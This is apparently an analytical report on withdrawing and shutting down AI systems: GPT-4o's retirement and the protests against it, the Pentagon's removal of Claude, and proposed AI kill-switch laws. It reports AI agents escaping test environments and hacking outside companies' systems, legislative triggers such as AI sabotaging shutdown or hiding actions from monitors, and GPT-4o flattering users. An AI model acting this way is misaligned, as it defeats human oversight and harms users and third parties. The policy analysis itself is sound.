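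OpenAI had some reason to want people off GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In August, days before the GPT-5 launch, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that month the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company over his conversations with GPT-4o. But OpenAI had presented the switch to GPT-5 as an upgrade and had not told users that it was removing GPT-4o for their safety.

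### What users said they had lost

The most careful study of the first protest, Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, covers 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, such as creative projects and carefully tuned instructions that no longer gave the same results. About 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One user wrote of being in "full grief mode", and others had given the model a name and felt that GPT-5 was a different person.

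The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who use a protest hashtag are not typical users. The study therefore shows what protesters felt, but not how common the feeling was among 700 million people.

Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts by subject and reason. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% mentioned its way of talking, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. But only about 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

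That last figure matters to anyone planning a shutdown. An engineer would call GPT-5 a good fallback for GPT-4o, since it did most of the same tasks and opened the same conversations, but someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a friend does not want a more capable model in its place. Lai found that protesters often tied their companion's identity to that one model, so moving to another company's chatbot would not have helped them either. Closing a bank poses a different problem, because depositors need their accounts to keep working and mostly don't mind which bank runs them.

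Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, treats it as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new model was worse. VentureBeat reports a harsher view from a critic named Terre, who argued that GPT-4o pleased people so well that it led them to fight its retirement, and that their campaign was evidence of the danger. On this view, an operator should expect the most resistance from the people most affected by a flattering model.

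Terre's argument has some force, and followers who had given the Unification Church large sums also defended it. But users would have behaved the same way if GPT-4o had simply been useful to lonely people, so the campaign alone is not enough to establish whether their attachment was harmful or helpful. The argument also omits the complaints about work and about OpenAI's conduct. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. The rate was 52% among posts that described the change as forced, though there were only 31 of these.

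Altman described users' attachment to particular models as "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, raises the possibility that such attachment could make people less willing to accept AI regulation. The GPT-4o case does not test this directly, because users were protesting a company's product decision rather than regulation. A government would have had other ways to resist the protesters, and might have had more public sympathy if it had cited a death.

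### The second retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had the warmth and creative abilities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so counting them could only lower the percentage, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people.

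Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In Wu's data, posting under the hashtag peaked around the day of the retirement, exceeding the previous August's peak. This time OpenAI did not give way. If the anger had come mainly from an unexpected loss of choice, two weeks' notice should have reduced it, although that was much less than the "plenty" of notice Altman had promised.

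The protest was louder, but OpenAI had less revenue at stake because nearly all its customers had moved to newer models in the six months since August. Businesses and universities with customized versions of GPT-4o had until 3 April to replace them, according to OpenAI. OpenAI has kept the API versions available even longer and plans to shut down the last of the standard ones on 14 January 2027, seventeen months after it first took the model out of ChatGPT.

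Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o. In October 2026 one asked OpenAI to publish the weights so that people could run the model themselves, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He complained that OpenAI considered the model too old to offer but too valuable to give away. If OpenAI agreed, it could never withdraw the model again. Retired models are almost never deleted, as Caswell (2026) explains in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, so campaigners have reason to think GPT-4o still exists. Users of a later model were upset too. When OpenAI set a retirement date for it in November 2026, they called the news "painful", Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

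### Comparing the three withdrawals

| | TikTok in the US | ChatGPT in Italy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 170 million | OpenAI gave no Italian figure | The default for most of 700 million in August 2025; 0.1% of users a day by January 2026 |
| Substitutes | Other video apps, but creators could not take their followers along | Bing's chatbot, or ChatGPT through a disguised connection | GPT-5 and later models, which some users rejected |
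| Who bore the cost | Creators, advertisers and viewers | Users, and OpenAI for a month | Attached users and people with work built around the model |
| Return | Within a day, and later under a joint venture | After four weeks, with changes | Within days for paying users, until February 2026 |

The results seem to depend more on whether the people losing the product can punish the decision-maker than on how many users it has. India banned TikTok even though the app had more users there than in the United States, and the second GPT-4o protest failed even though it was larger than the first. Voters could punish Trump and subscribers could leave OpenAI, but Italian users had no comparable way to put pressure on the Garante.

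A substitute helped only if people would accept it. OpenAI completed its second withdrawal after spending six months moving nearly everyone to a successor, and it gave the most time to the customers who had the most work to redo. The American government delayed the TikTok ban for a year without making similar preparations, such as helping creators build audiences elsewhere, so a shutdown would have been about as disruptive in January 2026 as in January 2025.

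All three products mattered a great deal to some people, but no hospital or bank had to close while they were offline. American officials were still unwilling to accept a lasting ban on TikTok, a video app. Withdrawing an AI model can cause more serious losses when an organization has built it into its operations, as US agencies had done with Claude before the government ordered them to stop using it in 2026.

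## The US government's order to stop using Claude, 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He gave them six months to phase the products out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Trump wanted this software gone, unlike TikTok, and other companies were eager to supply a replacement, so the main obstacle was the work of removing it.

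The Pentagon had to do most of that work. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence software company Palantir that the armed forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting. In March 2026 they were still using it in their campaign against Iran.

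### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

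Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives for ideology, and the company denied it.

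After months of talks, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to back down. Officials also said they might compel the company to cooperate under a Korean War law on defence production, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains. Trump announced his order about an hour before the deadline.

Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The government usually gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do business with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon said it had formally notified the company and that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026).

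Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would sue. He also read the designation more narrowly than Hegseth had, saying contractors could still use Claude in projects unrelated to the Pentagon, according to DW.

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the classified networks. It first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash inside and outside the company. If the Pentagon was willing to accept those limits from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic was probably as much about who sets the limits as about what they are.

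The government complained that Anthropic allowed too few uses of Claude, and US forces kept using it in wartime. Officials therefore never had to remove a system they believed to be dangerous. The Pentagon could keep using Claude until a replacement was ready, whereas officials who feared that a system was about to do serious damage would have a reason to stop it at once.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

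Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. Reworking everything that people had built around Claude took longer.

Maven, for example, uses prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters this in March, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the platform. Other developers had made their own AI agents to sift through large amounts of data and expected to lose them. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each of these uses separately.

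Any replacement then needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

Users also had to unlearn habits. They had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check, but another model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to rely too much on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. Officials therefore have a defensible reason to go slowly, since a rushed replacement in a targeting system could itself cause harm.

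Claude's limited role made it easier to remove. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent, and it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. People still did the work around it, so they could fall back on older methods. One official said staff were already searching some large datasets by hand, in Excel. If an agent ran a whole process by itself, there might be nobody left who remembered how to do the job.

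### How long people expected it to take

Officials and contractors gave widely different estimates in March 2026, partly because the estimates covered different things. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke only about getting started, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, who had helped the military adopt chatbots.

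| Who | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron Stanley | Starting to move operations in Iran off Claude | More than a month |
| An IT contractor | Recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products | Months |
| Trump and Hegseth | The whole phase-out | Six months |
| Joe Saunders | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one | 12 to 18 months |

The president announced the six-month deadline on the day of the quarrel, and nobody has shown that he based it on a study of the work. The project would have run well into 2027 by Saunders' figure, but he was talking about replacing a whole system. Putting a different model inside software that the Pentagon had already approved may need less checking.

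By June, with more than half of the six months gone, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Staff who waited for a settlement

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

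Nobody in the Reuters story described open refusal. One official considered the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". But a Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were in the middle of building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

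That was a sensible bet for a manager who cared only about the agency's own work. Removing Claude early would take months of work that would be wasted if there was a settlement, while removing it late carried little risk as long as other offices were late too. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, had declared the talks dead, but Amodei was reportedly trying to revive them. Some contractors faced the same choice and considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

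Any shutdown order that allows time for a phase-out is harder to carry out if people expect it to be reversed. The people who know the system best have usually built the most on it, and they can delay during the phase-out without disobeying the order.

Private companies had less reason to wait. Some defence technology firms dropped Claude soon after Hegseth's announcement, according to Capital Brief, even though Anthropic disputed his authority to ban all business with it. A firm that depended on Pentagon contracts could lose them if it wrongly assumed he lacked that authority. The Pentagon had also told its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and to start winding that down.

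### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco it contested the designation under a law that protects the defence industry's supply chain, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In Washington it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers government purchasing in general.

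In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case went on. The D.C. Circuit did not suspend the other designation, and the Pentagon kept removing Claude.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months after Trump's order. She struck down the designation before her and permanently blocked the ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). The NRA and the Trump Foundation had failed with similar complaints of political punishment, but Anthropic's succeeded, at least in this court.

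The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model after the designation. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Lin cited this in concluding that the security concerns were not sincere. If officials say a system is too risky to use but keep using it because it is useful, a judge has good reason to doubt them.

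Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. But she blocked the use of other powers to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had reasonably found a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

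Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an important operation. By this logic, the military's dependence on Claude was a reason to remove it, because a supplier with its own rules might interrupt the service. The same logic could discourage suppliers from keeping a strong power to stop their models, because a customer who can't tolerate an interruption will prefer a supplier who promises never to cause one, whatever the reason.

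### Agencies that kept buying Claude

The president's order had much less effect outside the Pentagon. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and again in July, when Lin's suspension was in place. The top IT official at the Department of Energy, which first bought Claude in 2024, said that "everybody wants" it. Anthropic had been offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user, and in September it extended the offer to the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

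The chief information officer who had counted on a settlement may therefore have been right to wait, if the agency was civilian, although the relief came from a judge rather than a settlement. An agency that obeyed promptly in March would have removed a product it was soon allowed to buy again.

Trump's officials disagreed about whether the dispute was over. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the two statements contradicted each other and that the designation had never made sense. Staff who had doubted in March that the order would last now had more reason to doubt it.

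### The Pentagon without Claude

The Pentagon narrowly missed the six-month deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations.

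If both men are right, the move took seven to eight months at most, much less than Saunders had estimated for certifying a new system. Bureaucracy slowed the move but did not stop it. But the Pentagon had unusual advantages. The president and the defence secretary both wanted the change and could end the careers of people who resisted it, and at least three large companies wanted the business.

The claim that nothing was lost deserves more caution, because Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven, so both had an interest in reporting a smooth transition. Michael's evidence was that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, other users had called Claude superior to its rivals. The models had changed in between, so both groups may have been right about the versions they used, but neither offered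 measurements of accuracy.

One official who spoke anonymously in September was less satisfied. At home, with a paid Claude account, the official could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from features missing on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which did not let the official build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Claude is better than ChatGPT, but it suggests that some staff had a strong reason to want their old tools back.

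Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the company said it was considering asking the full court to review the case, and the panel delayed the ruling's effect. As of the latest reports, from autumn 2026, one designation had been upheld and the other struck down. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and the Pentagon uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

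Michael now considers the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. With several approved models in place, removing any one of them should be easier next time. Removing all of them would be harder, because the Pentagon would have to go back to planning without AI, which it did not have to do when it gave up Anthropic's model. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and with AI one person can do it in four hours.

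## Laws and bills that allow an AI shutdown, 2024–2026

The US government used laws on government suppliers to try to remove Claude from the Pentagon, and a law on exports to have Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn. Congress did not write any of these laws to stop an AI system.

Since 2024, legislators in California, the European Union, Britain and Washington have worked on laws that directly address stopping AI. Only the European law is in force. American regulators also have an older power to make a company delete a model built with unlawfully obtained data, and they have used it several times.

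| | Who decides | How to challenge an order | Maximum penalty | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer, or a judge if the attorney general sues | Appeal to a higher court | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | No; the governor vetoed it |
| AI Act, EU | European Commission | EU courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known withdrawal of a model |
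| Amendment NC12, UK | Secretary of State | High Court | A criminal offence, with no penalty specified | No; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Secretary of Homeland Security | Petition to the secretary, or a federal appeals court | $20 million a day | No; not law |
| Model deletion orders, US | Federal Trade Commission or a federal judge | Federal appeals court | More than $50,000 per violation | Yes, since 2019 |

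### California's shutdown duty

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a similar ability to cut off the customer.

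The developer would normally decide when to use the switch. It would have to write down in advance when it would do so, and consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules and ask for an injunction, but no official could simply order a model shut down. An early draft had also listed full shutdown and deletion among the orders a court could make.

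Developers who publish their model weights objected that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded. Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. These developers could then comply, but the bill no longer required anyone to be able to shut down the downloaded copies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

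### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that ignores a request.

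The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems in general. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. Recall also takes the system out of service, or disables it, for organizations that already use it, so recall is the closest thing in the Act to a shutdown order.

Article 93 requires only that a withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". To demand that a developer reduce a risk, by contrast, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could do damage across the EU. EU law also requires withdrawals and recalls to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to have tried or considered something milder first.

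The procedure favours a negotiated result. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can waive this in an emergency. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

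Article 93 doesn't require anyone to arrange a substitute for customers who would lose the model. The Act does require high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a "stop" button or something similar so that the people overseeing them can halt them safely. In July 2026 the EU postponed this requirement until at least December 2027.

The first serious test of the new powers may involve two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models.

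An investigation might not lead to a withdrawal, and some lawyers doubt that the Commission has jurisdiction. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If the agents were running on unreleased models, the companies can argue that the incidents are exempt. The Commission's case would be easier if a version of the same model was already on sale in Europe, because its developer would then have a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

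### The British amendment and what replaced it

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends existing cybersecurity rules to more companies, including operators of data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a "last-resort" power to it. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a senior minister, the Secretary of State, could order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

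- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system in a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it;
- the result was reasonably likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

The AI system would not have to act on its own to meet the test. A hostile government's use of a model to attack the electricity grid would also qualify.

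Sobel's amendment would require data centres that train or run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Neither the EU's Article 93 nor the American bill requires anyone to rehearse a shutdown. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening.

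Other parts of the amendment are weaker. It only allows ministers to create the shutdown power through later regulations, so Parliament could pass it without the power ever being created. The criminal offence covers operators who neglect their preparations, but does not expressly cover one who prepares properly and then defies a shutdown order. If officials suspected an offence, they could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

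Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs, including two Conservatives, supported the amendment, but the government did not. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated it along with many other proposals on 16 June 2026. The Commons did not add it to the bill.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems.

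The government took the incidents seriously but preferred narrower measures. In September it declined to back Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was also considering changes to the cybersecurity bill, such as a way to identify and report near misses.

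A week later the government tabled its own amendment, intended to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) describes it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither article mentions a power to shut anything down.

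Neither House is known to have adopted the last-resort power. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Part 4 of the bill may still give ministers some of what Sobel wanted. It lets the Secretary of State give regulated organizations directions for national-security purposes, and a minister could try to use this power to have a dangerous system switched off. But data centres would not have had to install the equipment or practise a shutdown beforehand.

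### The incident behind the American bill

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. OpenAI contained the incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Press reports from the following days do not mention OpenAI withdrawing either model.

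Two days after the disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story on the website of Lieu's office, notes that AI companies had no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their models. In the story, Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law against Anthropic's models.

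The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Both definitions are provisional, since the secretary of homeland security would have to update them every year. The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
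- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it is unclear whether the government could have used the bill in the case that prompted it. OpenAI was running a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left that environment when they attacked a real company. A judge might well accept that this was no longer a test. Sponsors who want the law to cover a repeat of the Hugging Face incident could add a sentence about systems that escape the test environment.

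The incident must also have already happened. If intelligence officials learned that a model was likely to cause a disaster next week, but it had not yet misbehaved outside a test, the secretary could not use the emergency power. This limit protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it also means that the first disaster could happen before the secretary is allowed to act. However, the triggers for sabotage and concealment do not require any damage.

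### Graded responses, appeals and fines

The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order action "proportionate" to the incident. The order could suspend a single account, cut off all users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down completely. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and tell users how it might affect them.

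The company would also have to preserve the weights and its records of what the system did, so investigators could study the model afterwards. An order would therefore turn the system off without destroying it, despite the "kill switch" in the bill's name. The government would check compliance through audits or inspections of the company's premises, which is stricter than the sworn statement the Federal Trade Commission accepted from Everalbum.

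The bill also describes a wider set of graded measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk but no incident yet. These include slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take these measures but doesn't have to require it, so rules written in a hurry could leave out the backup, which customers would need most.

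A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it while waiting. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued. The penalty for disobeying an order can reach $20 million a day, and the penalty for other violations can reach $2 million a day.

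The higher fine would ruin the smallest companies the bill covers but might not deter the largest. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, while one with $20 billion takes in about $55 million. The larger company could pay the fine and keep its model running. The secretary could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and executives who defied the order would risk being held in contempt.

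The bill, H.R. 9917, was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, and is not known to have moved since. If it does not pass before the current U.S. Congress ends in early January 2027, Lieu and Moran will have to reintroduce it.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been ordering companies to delete algorithms since 2019. The trigger is the way a company got or used people's data, for example by deceiving them or by collecting information from children without their parents' consent. Most of these orders are settlements, in which the company gives up its right to appeal. If it later breaks the order, the FTC can seek a fine for each violation. Its main targets have been:

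| Company | Year | Data behind the model or algorithm | State of the business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook profiles | Closed in 2018 |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Users' photographs | Photo app closed in 2020 |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Children's details from a diet app | Operating |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Schoolchildren's details | US service closed in 2022 |
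| Ring, owned by Amazon | 2023 | Videos from customers' homes | Operating |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Shoppers' faces | Stopped using face recognition in 2020 |
| Avast | 2024 | Browsing histories | Data-selling subsidiary closed in 2020 |

In five of these seven cases, the company had closed the product or stopped using the system before the order came. Backpage's site was also already closed when Delaware dissolved the company. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a new face-recognition model trained without its users' photographs, so it could delete the old models and keep operating.

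Rite Aid is the most relevant case for a shutdown over harm. Its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or searched some of them. Besides ordering deletion, the FTC barred the company from using face recognition for security for five years. The ban resembles the partial ousters of the optical companies in Ohio and Oregon, since Rite Aid lost one activity and kept its pharmacies.

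The FTC asked for less in a case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, announced the same day as its case against Ring. Amazon had kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honour some parents' requests to delete them. It paid $25 million and had to delete certain recordings, but not the speech models it had already trained. The two offences were different, so this doesn't prove that the FTC spared Alexa because so many people used it. But the FTC has never made a company delete a general-purpose model that other businesses relied on.

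A regulator also cannot use this power against a dangerous model whose developer obtained the data lawfully. Even when the power applies, deleting a model can be ineffective because the engineers retain what they learned from building it.

### Shared data centres and sudden interruptions

A data centre usually runs software for many customers, so if a minister closed one to stop a single AI system, every other customer in the building could lose service too. In the Commons debate on Sobel's amendment, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the British market for public cloud computing. According to Hansard, she had asked ministers for seven years how far the government depends on the two companies, and found that nobody keeps count. A minister who ordered a large data centre to close would not know in advance which public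 services would stop.

Sobel's amendment allows a narrower order against the AI system alone, which would usually do less damage. Such an order might not be enough if the system had also compromised the software that runs the data centre. The amendment does not require the minister to weigh the harm of a shutdown against the harm it would prevent, although large-scale disruption of essential services is one of the disasters the power is meant to prevent.

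Sobel responds by pointing to the scale of the danger. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes him telling The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike". ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on the amendment, stresses that the power is for emergencies only. If the danger is that great, closing a data centre would do little harm by comparison. But the minister would have to decide on "reasonable grounds", perhaps within hours, that the danger existed, while the harm from closing the data centre would be certain.

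The same worry applies to the American bill. TechRepublic warns that a government order could suddenly leave a business without a model it depends on, unless it has a replacement ready. The bill's graded measures partly address this, because a secretary could slow a model down while its users moved their work elsewhere. But moving can take a long time, as the Pentagon found with Claude. Switching to an earlier version of the same model would be quicker, but that version might have the same fault.

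Lieu has mostly had to answer a different complaint, that the bill would hold back American companies. He compares it to crash testing for cars and says it doesn't slow companies down as they build their models. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The comparison is fair for developers, who would have to build little that a careful company does not already have, but it is less reassuring for a customer whose model stops without warning.

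### Systems that run in several countries

Large providers run copies of the same model in many countries and can send a user's request to any of them. A British order to close a data centre would stop the copies in that building, but the provider's software might redirect British users to copies abroad. If the model were attacking British networks from a data centre in Virginia, Sobel's power would not cover it.

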